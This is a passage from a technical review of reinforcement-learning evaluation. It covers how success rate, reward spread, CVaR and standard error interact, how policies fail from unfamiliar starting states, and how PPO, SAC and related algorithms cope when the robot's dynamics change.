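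A seed's pass-or-fail result can be much noisier than its score. Reveron-Fonseca also trained agents with memory and counted a seed as having acquired the task if its success rate passed a threshold at two consecutive checks during training. Replaying the same saved networks with new random draws changed the result for 8 of 30 seeds. A count of successful seeds should therefore use enough rollouts per seed to put each one clearly above or below the threshold.

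### How failures create spread

As before, $p$ is the success rate, and $\mu_S$ and $\mu_F$ are the average returns of successes and failures. Let $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ be the variances inside the two groups, and write $\Delta=\mu_S-\mu_F$ for the gap. The overall mean lies $(1-p)\Delta$ from the successes' mean and $p\Delta$ from the failures' mean, so the gap between the groups contributes

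$$p\,(1-p)^2\Delta^2+(1-p)\,p^2\Delta^2=p(1-p)\Delta^2$$

to the variance. With the variation inside each group, the total is

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=p\,\sigma_S^2+(1-p)\,\sigma_F^2+p(1-p)(\mu_S-\mu_F)^2$$

The last term is largest when half of the rollouts succeed, and it vanishes when all of them succeed or all fail. With a gap of 1,000 and no variation inside the groups, the standard deviations are:

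| Success rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 90% | 300 |
| 80% | 400 |
| 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 0% | 0 |

If a robot carries heavier and heavier loads until it fails every time, its reward spread first rises and then falls back to zero. Judged by low spread alone, the robot would seem to cope better with the heaviest load than with a moderate one. Xu and Tran's controller that never raised its pendulum also had a low spread. A standard deviation of 300 is ambiguous too, since it fits a success rate of either 90% or 10%.

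The formula squares the gap between success and failure rewards, so the spread is the same whether failures earn more or less than successes. Rewards can also vary widely among failures. In *Inverted Pendulum*, a policy that always drops the pole, at a time uniformly distributed over the 1,000 steps, has a success rate of 0% and a reward standard deviation of about 289.

When each rollout scores only 1 or 0, rewards don't vary within the success and failure groups, and the gap between the groups is 1, so the variance is $p(1-p)$. Reveron-Fonseca's agents without memory succeeded in about 59% of episodes, which gives a variance of 0.242. The four measured components add up to 0.244.

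The relation between success and spread across seeds is less consistent. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) compared many configurations of four methods that learn to reach goals from fixed datasets. The more successful configurations of two methods, CRL and QRL, often varied more between seeds, while those of GCIVL varied less on two of the four tasks. The formula suggests one possible reason. If each seed either learns the task or doesn't, variance rises as a configuration improves until half of the seeds learn, then falls.

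### Choosing a measure

The table compares the usual measures of spread for policy B and the steady policy A, assuming that A's returns follow a normal distribution around 800.

| Measure | Definition | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 20 | 400 |
| Interquartile range | 75th percentile minus 25th | 27 | 0 |
| 5th-to-95th percentile range | 95th percentile minus 5th | 66 | 1,000 |
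| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation divided by mean | 2.5% | 50% |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 10% | Mean of the lowest 10% of returns | 765 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 25% | Mean of the lowest 25% of returns | 775 | 200 |

B has an interquartile range of zero even though it fails in 20% of rollouts. Its failures all lie below the 25th percentile, so both quartiles are 1,000. The interquartile range suits a study of typical behaviour, but it is the worst measure in the table for detecting rare failures.

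The 5th-to-95th percentile range includes B's failures. If B failed in only 4% of rollouts, the range would exclude them. The 5th percentile would be 1,000 and the range would be zero, but the standard deviation would still be 196.

Unusually high returns increase the standard deviation just as unusually low ones do. A policy that returns 800 in 80% of rollouts and 1,800 in the rest has a standard deviation of 400, the same as B, but it never returns less than 800. This can happen when some test environments are easier than the nominal one, for example because a lighter robot can run faster.

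The **coefficient of variation** divides the standard deviation by the mean, which allows comparisons between tasks with different reward scales, but it depends on where zero lies on the scale. Adding 1,000 to every return leaves B's behaviour and standard deviation unchanged but cuts its coefficient of variation from 50% to 22%. The coefficient can be very large when the mean is close to zero, and it is negative when the mean is negative, as in Xu and Tran's experiments.

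Some scaling is still useful when one method scores much higher than another. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, measured how much an algorithm's score drops when it uses the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) for every task. They point out that the absolute drop makes methods that never score well look better than they are, so they divide it by the method's best score. On seven continuous-control tasks, SAC lost 17.5% of its best score and PPO lost 37.9%. The experiment sampled hyperparameters from a range centred on a configuration tuned for SAC, which may have favoured SAC.

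**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)**, the average of the worst returns, is the only measure in the table that gets worse when every rollout fails with a low return. If B failed every time, its standard deviation would be zero, and its CVaR would also be zero, the lowest return B can get. CVaR is harder to misread because it measures how low the worst returns are, not how spread out they are. The tester should choose what fraction of returns to average before the test, since moving from the worst 10% to the worst 25% raises B's CVaR from 0 to 200.

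CVaR averages only the worst returns, so estimating it takes many rollouts. With 100 rollouts, the worst 10% is ten returns and the worst 1% is one. CVaR also depends on the reward function. If every step carries a penalty, an episode that fails early can have a higher return than one that succeeds, and a failing policy can then have the best CVaR.

### Spread and uncertainty about the mean

The standard deviation describes how much individual returns vary. The standard error describes how far the estimated mean is likely to be from the true mean:

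$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt n}$$

for $n$ independent rollouts. With 100 rollouts, policy B has a standard error of 40 and a 95% confidence interval for the mean of about 722 to 878. With 10,000 rollouts, the standard error is 4 and the interval is about 792 to 808. B still fails in a fifth of its rollouts. A paper could correctly report 800 ± 4 for it, and a hurried reader might take B to be steadier than A, reported as 800 ± 20 with the standard deviation.

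For this reason, Tanaka and Mahmood object to using standard errors and confidence intervals as measures of variation. They also mention the confidence interval around the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the scores), which is popular in recent papers. Policy B's interquartile mean is 1,000 because all its failures fall in the lowest quarter of returns, which the calculation discards.

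Intervals over training seeds also shrink as seeds are added. In the *CRAX* benchmark, using ten seeds narrowed the 95% interval to about 5% of the mean score on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest. Such an interval is the right measure for deciding which algorithm has the higher average, but someone who plans to train and use one policy needs to know how much individual policies differ.

If a paper gives only a standard error and the number of independent runs, readers can recover the standard deviation by multiplying the error by the square root of that number. If the paper doesn't say what the ± sign stands for, they can't tell whether a large value after it reflects a variable policy or a small sample.

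### One hundred training runs per task

Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 seeds per task with both SAC and PPO. Eleven of their 59 tasks came from Gymnasium and 48 from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns lie between 0 and 1,000. Each PPO run lasted 10 million steps and each SAC run 1 million. A run's score is an average over all its training episodes, so fast learning raises it.

The 100 scores for each algorithm and task were tested to see whether they could have come from a normal distribution. The test found significant evidence against this in about 68% of cases.

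On the pendulum swing-up task, the range from one standard deviation below PPO's mean score to one above left out the 30% of runs that failed, whose scores lay near zero. The mixture formula suggests that this is normal. If successes all return one value and failures another, the failures lie $p\Delta$ below the mean, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta$. Their distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is

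$$\frac{p\,\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\Delta}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If every successful run earns the same reward and every failed run earns the same lower reward, the failures lie √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations below the mean, where p is the fraction of runs that fail. This distance is more than 1 whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. It is about 1.5 with 30% failures and 3 with 10%. A band of one standard deviation around the mean therefore leaves out the failures when they are a minority and easy to overlook.

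Tanaka and Mahmood propose percentiles instead. Their measure divides the 5th-to-95th percentile range by the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores on the task:

$$\frac{P_{95}-P_5}{\text{maximum}-\text{minimum}}\times 100\%$$

On the Gymnasium tasks, the highest and lowest possible returns are hard to work out, so the paper uses the highest and lowest returns seen in its experiments. It suggests 5% as a reasonable value for the spread because image-recognition networks, trained 100 times each for comparison, never varied by more than that.

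For the DeepMind tasks, they compared PPO and SAC with two versions of TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of the task and uses it to plan ahead. These are the averages for PPO, SAC and the original TD-MPC, as percentages of the possible score:

| | PPO | SAC | TD-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile range, whole training run | 29.3 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| Percentile range, last 100,000 steps | 33.4 | 25.3 | 10.5 |
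| Median run's score, whole training run | 28.9 | 26.4 | 39.8 |
| 5th-percentile run's score, whole training run | 20.6 | 22.2 | 33.7 |

SAC varied less than PPO, both over all of training and near the end. Their median scores were similar, and SAC's bad runs were slightly better than PPO's. But both algorithms varied far more than the image-recognition networks.

The percentile ranges in the table cover only 21 of the 48 tasks. Tanaka and Mahmood left out the other 27 because at least one of the four algorithms scored below 200 on them even in its 95th-percentile run. Runs that all fail have a narrow spread, so including these tasks could have improved an algorithm's average even though it had learned nothing. PPO scored below 200 on 26 of the excluded tasks and SAC on 24, so the comparison between them applies to the easier tasks. It also used default hyperparameters and ten times as many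 training steps for PPO.

When they tested ways of rescaling the signals inside the networks, they again reported each change in spread together with the change in the median score, since the spread would also shrink if every run collapsed. The rescaling generally narrowed PPO's spread or raised its scores, while SAC's spread stayed about the same or grew.

Average learning curves can also mislead. On the pendulum task, PPO's average curve runs between the successful and failed runs and resembles neither. Tanaka and Mahmood instead draw every run faintly and highlight the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. With only five runs, the 5th percentile is close to the worst run. If 30% of runs fail, there is a 17% chance that all five succeed.

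This variation is all between training runs under unchanged physics, so SAC's lower spread doesn't show that its policies are more robust to changed dynamics. For example, a hundred training runs could produce nearly identical policies that all fail when the robot gets heavier.

### How returns change around a policy's parameters

Policies from the same training run can also differ sharply in return, even when they are only one update apart. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) collected 600 policies from PPO, SAC and TD3, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) per seed. For each policy, they computed 1,000 alternative next updates, each from a different batch of training data, and ran every updated policy once. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and the starting state was fixed, so any difference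 in return came from the policies' weights.

Policies with similar average returns after an update had very different spreads. Rahn and colleagues measured failures as the share of updated policies whose return was less than half of the most common return. This share was above zero for many policies and reached roughly 10%. In one pair of SAC policies for the hopper, the policy that more often had low returns after an update had learned a curved gait that was sometimes faster but unstable, while the other hopped upright and more steadily.

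They then took TD3 policies prone to such failures and compared successful and failing rollouts. Both usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the policy made a sudden misstep in the failing rollout. The two-legged walker fell, which ended the rollout. The half cheetah, whose rollouts don't end early, got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The low returns came from these sudden failures rather than slightly worse movement throughout.

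A theoretical paper by Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, explains how tiny changes in the weights can have such large effects. In some systems, two nearly identical trajectories move apart exponentially, by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ per step. If they separate by 1% per step, the difference after 1,000 steps is about 21,000 times the original one, unless physical limits stop it from growing. Wang and colleagues show that for infinitely long rollouts, the discounted return can lose its gradient with respect to the weights when

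$$\lambda>-\log\gamma$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the threshold is a separation of about 1% per step. If rollouts have limited length and the dynamics are smooth, the gradient always exists, but the return can still change very steeply.

Rahn and colleagues also made some policies less fragile by continuing to train them with TD3 but rejecting any update that noticeably lowered the CVaR of the returns after a further update. After 40 steps, this had reduced the share of failures more than ordinary TD3 had. They chose CVaR because minimising the share of failures could have favoured policies that always perform badly, since these have no failures relative to their own usual return.

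This method is expensive because every decision takes many extra rollouts. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried a cheaper alternative for PPO. They trained a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. They then reduced the advantage estimates in states where the predicted distribution had heavy tails, as measured by its kurtosis, a statistic that grows with extreme values. These are the standard deviations of return after one more update, averaged over ten seeds:

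| Task | PPO | PPO with rejected updates | PPO with distributional critic | The same critic with the kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 94 | 77 |
| Half cheetah | 265 | 370 | 313 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 234 | 58 |
| Walker | 799 | 643 | 1,246 | 196 |

The penalty cut the walker's spread by 75% but raised the half cheetah's by 56%. Jabs and colleagues think the penalty helps when the ordinary critic's predictions correlate weakly with actual returns. That correlation was 0.20 for the walker and 0.74 for the half cheetah, but four tasks are too few to establish the rule. They also report that final returns remained comparable, so a narrower spread can't be explained by all the policies becoming equally poor.

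*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measured how far random changes could move a policy's weights before half of 64 altered copies lost the task. Evolution strategies train a policy by scoring randomly altered copies of it. Policies trained this way generally tolerated larger changes than PPO policies, by a factor of 2.2 to 5.7 depending on how the paper defined losing the task. The comparison included only policies that had solved the task before their weights were changed, which excluded 27% of the PPO checkpoints.

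A frozen policy receives no further updates, so these results matter mainly for choosing which checkpoint to freeze. Two checkpoints with the same mean reward may have very different gaits, and Rahn and colleagues advise against automatically using the last one. They suggest that a policy with a narrow distribution may also cope better with unexpected disturbances after deployment. That is plausible for an unstable gait, but their experiments changed the policy's weights, not the robot's mass or the ground friction, so testing this still requires changing the physics.

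### Reading mean, success rate and spread together

The table below compares a perturbed test of one frozen policy with the nominal test. "Spread" means the standard deviation of reward over individual rollouts. If the data come from several seeds, the table applies to each policy separately.

| Mean reward | Success rate | Spread | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | High | Low | The policy handles the change | Whether the change took effect |
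| Slightly lower | High | High | A few severe failures, or successes of uneven quality | The worst 10% of returns |
| Lower | High | Low | Every rollout is slower or uses more effort | Which part of the reward fell |
| Lower | Around 50% | High | The policy succeeds in some conditions and fails in others | Success rate by environment and starting state |
| Lower | Near zero | Low | Nearly all rollouts fail in a similar way | When and why the rollouts end |
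| Lower | Near zero | High | Rollouts fail at different times or after different amounts of progress | The survival curve |
| About the same or higher | Near zero | Low | The reward favours failure, or the pass mark is too strict | The reward formula, early termination and the success rule |

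## Starting from unfamiliar states

Suppose a policy always balances the pole when it starts upright and always drops it when it starts tilted 8 degrees. Both tests use the same mass, friction and motor strength as training, so each action still has the same effect. Either the policy chooses bad actions in states that were rare in training, or no action could have kept the pole from falling.

### Why unchanged dynamics don't protect a policy

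Training covers few states because rollouts begin in a narrow range and a policy that balances well keeps the pole near upright, so most of the later data comes from there. Xu and Tran trained their balancing controllers from starting values between −0.08 and 0.08 for the cart's position, the pole's angle and both velocities, in metres, radians and seconds. They later tested positions and angles between −0.2 and 0.2 and velocities between −10 and 10. By volume, the training range is about one hundred-thousandth of the test range.

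A policy may have already seen a starting state outside its training range. An untrained policy drops the pole constantly, and the pole passes through 8 degrees each time it falls. But those rollouts are failures, so they contain few examples of a good recovery from that angle.

Training adjusts the network's weights to suit the states in its data but does not directly control its output in other states. Two networks can produce the same force in every familiar state and opposite forces at 8 degrees, an angle outside that data. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) construct a minimal case in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* in which success from the tested starting states does not determine success from others.

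Mistakes also compound. An image classifier's error doesn't affect which picture it sees next, but a policy that pushes the cart the wrong way leads to a worse and probably less familiar state. After a few such steps, no action may be able to keep the pole from falling.

### A success map for the pole on a cart

A success map shows where this happens, using a heatmap of success rate with starting angle and starting speed on the axes. The successful cells estimate the policy's **region of attraction**, the set of starting states from which the controlled system settles at its target.

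Take an invented pole 1 metre long, with all its mass at the top, on a cart that can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². If the track is long enough and friction is negligible, then for small angles

$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g}{\ell}\,\theta-\frac{a}{\ell}$$

where $\theta$ is the pole's angle, $\ell$ its length, $g$ gravity, and $a$ the cart's acceleration towards the side the pole leans to. A single number determines whether the pole can still be saved. This is the angle plus an allowance for how fast it is changing:

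$$z=\theta+\frac{\dot\theta}{\omega},\qquad \omega=\sqrt{g/\ell}\approx 3.13\ \text{per second},\qquad \dot z=\omega\Big(z-\frac{a}{g}\Big)$$

At the cart's full acceleration, $a/g$ is 0.153 radians, or 8.8 degrees. If $z$ is larger than that, no controller can stop it from growing.

Suppose $z$ never exceeded 3 degrees in the training data. The policy learned to accelerate in proportion to $z$, reaching 0.75 m/s² at 3 degrees, and its output happens to stay constant at larger angles. The policy can therefore recover only if $z$ is below 4.4 degrees. In the map below, a tilted pole with negative speed is moving back towards upright.

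| Starting angle | −20°/s | −10°/s | At rest | 10°/s | 20°/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Avoidable failure | Success | Success | Success | Avoidable failure |
| 3° | Success | Success | Success | Avoidable failure | Hopeless |
| 6° | Success | Success | Avoidable failure | Hopeless | Hopeless |
| 9° | Success | Avoidable failure | Hopeless | Hopeless | Hopeless |

The policy succeeds from 9 of the 20 starts, or 45%. No controller could recover from six of the others, so the policy's success rate over recoverable starts is 9 out of 14, or 64%. Starting angle alone would be a poor predictor of success, because the policy recovers from 9 degrees if the pole is swinging back toward upright fast enough and fails from 0 degrees if it is swinging away.

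When the system starts at rest at 6 degrees, the policy pushes in the right direction but too weakly. After about 0.32 seconds, $z$ passes 8.8 degrees, and from then on even a perfect controller that took over would fail.

Real maps have blurrier edges. If the cart's position or the action noise varies, cells near the boundary have success rates between 0% and 100%, and estimating each rate takes many rollouts. The map also shows only two of the four state quantities. The cart's position and velocity matter too, but a grid over all four would be very large.

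Xu and Tran instead sampled 5,000 starts at random, then searched around the successful ones, for a total of 80,979. A start counted as successful if the pole was within 0.05 radians of upright in the last second of a 40-second run and the cart never strayed more than 0.2 metres from the centre. In a detailed simulation of their laboratory machine, a controller trained on that simulation succeeded from 57% of the starts, and one trained on a simplified linear model succeeded from 20%. Both used REINFORCE, an early predecessor of PPO. The percentages compare the two controllers, but they don't measure the size of the region from which either one succeeds, because the search concentrated on places where some controller had already succeeded.

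Another alternative to a grid is to train a second network to predict the region. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network whose output should be 0 at the target state and 1 everywhere outside the region, even under the worst allowed disturbances. The paper trains this network partly on simulated rollouts and assumes that the sampled area contains the whole region. If it doesn't, the estimated boundary will be wrong.

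### Telling a bad policy from a hopeless start

No simple formula like the one above exists for a walking robot, so the tester again needs a reference controller. If the reference succeeds from a start where the tested policy failed, the start is recoverable and the failure is due to the policy. If both fail, the result is inconclusive.

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained their reference agents from the altered starting states. They studied a deep Q-network (DQN), a type of Q-learning agent, on a version of Amidar, an Atari game in which the player earns points by covering the line segments of a board while avoiding five enemies. The normal game always starts in the same state.

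The tests used two kinds of unfamiliar state. Some were reachable in normal play but off the agent's usual path. The agent got to these by playing for 100 to 900 steps and then taking 10 or 20 random actions, or by taking over a game that a person or another agent had begun. The other states were unreachable in play and were created by editing the game before it started.

In one example, filling in a single line segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though it left less of the board to cover. With up to four segments filled in or the player moved to a random position, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without covering any segments. The network also consistently overestimated how much reward the agent would get from unfamiliar states.

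The reference agents, each trained on one kind of edit, show which of these starting states were playable. The table gives each reference agent's reward as a share of the original agent's reward in the normal game.

| Edit to the starting state | Reward of an agent trained on it |
|---|---|
| One line segment added | 94% |
| Player moved to a random position | 90% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
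| One enemy moved along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |

The original agent's failures from random positions and filled segments were therefore mostly avoidable. The 14% score is strange because removing enemies should make the game easier. That reference agent most likely trained badly, so its low score isn't evidence that those starts are hard.

Reference agents can fail to learn because, as Wang and Liu (2025) point out in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, an agent may never earn any reward from a damaging start. They first used supervised learning to make the agent act in altered states roughly as it did in normal ones, then resumed reinforcement learning from a mixture of starting states.

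They tested agents in Overcooked, a cooking game. They placed onions or dishes where the agent would be most likely to change its actions, which greatly reduced the rewards of two widely used kinds of agent. They allowed only arrangements that could arise from the normal start. This rule keeps the test realistic, but an agent may still be unable to recover from a state that can arise this way. For example, a falling pole can easily reach 11 degrees, and by then it may be too late to balance it.

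Ide and colleagues used a reference model to choose new starting states for testing pretrained models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In six of ten tasks in a standard benchmark, the object to be picked up was in the same place in all 50 starting states. They moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept the 27 of 50 combinations of task and placement in which the reference model succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and π0.5 had each succeeded from about 98% of the standard starts, but from the selected new ones X-VLA succeeded 22.1% of the time and π0.5 89.5%. The reference model's success showed that a robot of this kind could do the tasks from these starts, so impossible starts don't explain X-VLA's low score. Choosing starts this way may still favour models that resemble the reference, so they repeated the selection with other models. No model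 did better on the selected starts than on the standard ones in any task.

### What training from varied starts changes

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained very simple policies with a method related to TRPO and PPO. Some of these policies were just a weighted sum of the robot's measurements. Their simulated walker moved well from its usual upright start, but a small push knocked it over and it couldn't get up. When they changed a simulated swimmer's heading, it couldn't turn back. Since these policies were so simple, large networks can't be the only cause of brittleness.

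They then started the walker on the ground in some training rollouts and gave the swimmer random headings. They also removed early termination and changed the rewards to encourage standing up from the ground. To find out which change helped, they trained the walker and hopper in three ways: with early termination, without it, and with varied starts. In the test, they started every robot in the same state and pushed it for half a second. A push during a rollout is much like a new start, because it puts the robot in an unfamiliar state and leaves its dynamics unchanged afterwards. Varied starts were important for travelling furthest after a push, even though training had included no pushes. The test measured distance, so it doesn't give a success rate.

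Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO from a fixed set of 1 to 100 starting states and tested it from 100 others. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the mean return from training starts minus the mean return from new ones. On a simple reaching task, the gap was small for every number of training starts. On a task in which an arm throws a ball into a box, policies trained from one or two starts did badly from new ones, but training from five starts removed most of the gap.

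They then multiplied the starting state by up to 100. These are the throwing policy's mean returns, where values closer to zero are better:

| Training starts | Normal width | 20 times wider | 100 times wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.1 | −101.1 | −110.3 |
| 2 | −74.6 | −78.4 | −84.8 |
| 5 | −52.8 | −53.9 | −64.5 |
| 10 | −53.7 | −56.7 | −70.7 |
| 100 | −49.7 | −50.3 | −58.9 |

Training from five starts instead of one raised the mean by 48 points, while making the range of starts 20 times wider lowered it by less than 4 points in every row. But the random number that set each start also set the position of the box, so much of the improvement may have come from learning to aim. The study does not report success rates or the spread between rollouts. It also had no reference controller, so some of the drop at 100 times the width may have been unavoidable.

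Widening the distribution of starting states doesn't move its centre. Zhao and colleagues' formula for starting states has separate terms for a moved centre and a larger spread, and a tester should treat the two separately. A widened test also mixes familiar and unfamiliar starts. For example, if the ranges of four independent variables double, only one test start in sixteen falls inside the training range.

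Training for longer did not make up for a lack of varied starting states. When Zhang and colleagues used five boxes and a single training start, test performance first improved and then fell as training continued. Witty and colleagues found that training until the score levelled off made performance in unfamiliar states slightly worse. Beginning each training game with up to 50 random actions almost doubled the reward in human-started and edited games.

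Further training on a narrow range of starts can make a model worse at starts it already handled well. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on demonstrations of single tasks, all with the object in its usual place. On one task, success stayed at 100% with the object in that place but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% when the object was moved. Success with moved objects fell in all 21 combinations of task and training recipe. This was imitation learning, but the same could happen to a policy trained by reinforcement learning if its data stopped including the wider range of starts.

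### Replay data, fresh data and the missing comparison

SAC and DDPG might train on a wider range of states than PPO because they keep old data. If the pole stays up for all 1,000 steps of each episode, a PPO batch of 2,048 steps, the size Zhang and colleagues used, contains about two episode starts. A replay buffer of a million steps contains at least 1,000, and it may still include early rollouts in which the policy often dropped the pole. The actor also trains on those states, which may help keep its output sensible there.

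But this advantage depends on the setup. PPO often runs in thousands of simulators at once, so each batch can contain thousands of starts. A full replay buffer discards its oldest data. The critic may also learn from a stored fall that a state is bad without the actor learning how to escape from it.

Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, compared the algorithms on simulated arms whose best possible controller is known exactly. They chose the optimal solution first, then derived dynamics that fit it. The table gives each policy's excess cost as a multiple of the optimal cost (lower is better), with 95% intervals.

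| Algorithm | Varied starts | One fixed start |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 332 (49–845) | 65 (37–96) |
| SAC | 165 (46–347) | 1,510 (800–2,440) |
| TD3 | 59 (36–86) | 1,530 (761–2,690) |
| DDPG | 2,290 (912–3,830) | 648 (251–1,340) |

SAC and TD3 had the lowest average costs with varied starts, and PPO had by far the lowest with a fixed one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that varied starts fill the replay buffer with more useful data. But DDPG also has a replay buffer, and it did worst of the four with varied starts, so stored data can't be the whole explanation. The intervals for PPO and SAC overlap widely with varied starts, and even the best average there is about 60 times the optimal cost. The experiment didn't test policies on a wider range of starts than they had trained on.

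*PPO vs. SAC* (2026) measured success rates for a two-armed space robot on targets in the outer 3 centimetres of its reach, which training had excluded. Over five training seeds, SAC's average success rate fell from 78.6% on familiar targets to 68.6% on the new ones (95% interval 60.0% to 76.8%). PPO's fell from 7.4% to 2.6% (0.2% to 6.0%). SAC kept 87% of its original success rate and PPO only 35%, though SAC lost more percentage points. PPO had barely learned the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a competent PPO policy would cope. The test also changed the targets rather than the robot's starting posture.

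Old data may hinder an agent that keeps learning after its starting state changes. In Wibowo and colleagues' gridworld, DQN, which reuses old data from a replay buffer, stayed well below its earlier success rate after the agent's starting side changed. A2C, which trains on fresh data, recovered much of its loss. PPO also trains on fresh data but recovered only partly, so the pattern isn't consistent.

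Schwartz and colleagues tested frozen PPO and SAC policies from random starts but left out DDPG. No published experiment appears to have trained all three algorithms from the same narrow range of starts, with several seeds each, and then reported success rate and reward spread over wider ranges of recoverable starts. Even that experiment would not isolate the effect of replay, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. A cleaner test would train SAC with several replay buffer sizes, keep everything else the same, and compare how success varies across starting states.

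## Policies trained at fixed dynamics and tested at others

A robot with a worn motor can fall over even when it starts from a state in the training data. The policy sends the same command as in training, but the command now has less effect. The robot drifts into states outside the training data, where the policy's commands may be wrong even for a new motor.

### A pole whose motor delivers 80% of its force

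Take the invented pole from the previous section, 1 metre long, on a cart that can accelerate at up to 1.5 m/s². The quantity $z$ is the pole's angle plus an allowance for its speed, and it shrinks only while the cart's acceleration is greater than $gz$. If the policy commands an acceleration of $k\,gz$ and the motor delivers a fraction $m$ of it, then

$$\dot z=-\omega\,(mk-1)\,z,\qquad \omega\approx 3.13\ \text{per second}$$

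The pole recovers if $mk$ is above 1 and falls if $mk$ is below 1. The table compares a firm policy with a gentle one. The firm policy has $k=1.46$, like the policy used for the success map in the previous section. The gentle policy has $k=1.2$, which a reward that penalises effort might favour.

| Motor strength | Gentle policy | Firm policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $z$ halves every 1.1 seconds | $z$ halves every 0.5 seconds |
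| 90% | $z$ halves every 2.8 seconds | $z$ halves every 0.7 seconds |
| 80% | $z$ doubles every 5.5 seconds | $z$ halves every 1.3 seconds |

With a new motor, both policies recover from every familiar starting state, so their success rates are equal. With the motor at 90%, the gentle policy takes 2.5 times as long to recover, and at 80% it fails every time.

That failure starts slowly. From $z=2$ degrees, the cart accelerates slightly too little, and $z$ rises to 3 degrees in 3.2 seconds. Larger values never occurred in training, and as in the earlier example, the policy's output happens to stay constant beyond that point. The fall then speeds up, and after another 1.1 seconds $z$ passes 7 degrees, the most that the weakened motor could correct at full power. The policy never commanded more than 0.62 m/s², although the motor could still deliver 1.2 m/s². A test with a three-second limit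 would have counted this rollout as a success.

The policy can't correct for the weak motor because its input contains only the current positions and velocities. A policy with memory could in principle detect that its last few commands produced too little movement and issue stronger ones.

Extra mass can have exactly the same effect as a weak motor. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, a set of simulated tasks for comparing controllers, give the frictionless equation for a pole of mass $m_p$ and length $2l$ on a cart of mass $m_c$, pushed with force $F$:

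$$\ddot\theta=\frac{g\sin\theta-\cos\theta\,\dfrac{F+m_p l\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{m_c+m_p}}{l\left(\dfrac43-\dfrac{m_p\cos^2\theta}{m_c+m_p}\right)}$$

If the cart and the pole both become 25% heavier, the ratio $m_p/(m_c+m_p)$ stays the same and $F/(m_c+m_p)$ falls by 20%. If only the pole becomes heavier, the denominator in the equation for the pole's angular acceleration also shrinks, so the pole tips over faster. Shortening the pole also makes it tip faster. At half the length, a small tilt grows by the same factor in 71% of the time, so a correction that used to arrive on time arrives late. Timing probably matters even more for walking robots, since a leg that swings too slowly lands after the body has moved too far forward.

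### An early comparison of TRPO, PPO and DDPG

In 2019, Zhao and colleagues published one of the first broad tests of how policies trained with fixed physics perform when the physics changes. They used TRPO, PPO and DDPG to train policies on five simulated tasks: a pendulum on a cart, a double pendulum, a two-legged walker, a hopper and a half cheetah. They trained 12 policies per algorithm and task for 4 million steps each, then ran 20 test rollouts per policy in each condition.

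For the dynamics tests, the simulator drew new physical parameters from a normal distribution around the nominal values at the start of each rollout. It varied only masses for the two pendulums, but masses, friction and gravity for the other three robots. A constant wind also acted on the walker and the hopper. Separate tests added noise at every step to the observations, the actions or the physical parameters.

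The size of the variation, $\sigma$, increased from test to test. Because nobody knows in advance how much a real robot will vary, Zhao and colleagues combined the average returns $\eta_{\sigma_n}$ at all $N$ sizes into one number, the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC}=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Delta\sigma\;\eta_{\sigma_n}$$

where $\Delta\sigma$ is the step between sizes. The best pendulum scores come to almost exactly 1,000, the highest possible return, so the steps appear to add up to 1. The area is then simply the average return over the tested sizes. These are the areas for the dynamics tests. The last column is for PPO policies trained with randomised physics.

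| Task | PPO | TRPO | DDPG | PPO, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,114 ± 567 | 2,648 ± 418 | 1,929 ± 840 | 2,233 ± 602 |
| Hopper | 1,640 ± 507 | 1,623 ± 374 | 1,074 ± 358 | 1,940 ± 425 |
| Half cheetah | 1,871 ± 584 | 2,265 ± 1,191 | 1,964 ± 452 | 3,748 ± 1,551 |
| Pendulum | 942 ± 178 | 676 ± 371 | 609 ± 281 | 999 ± 2 |
| Double pendulum | 7,014 ± 851 | 6,104 ± 1,530 | 2,216 ± 916 | 8,174 ± 178 |

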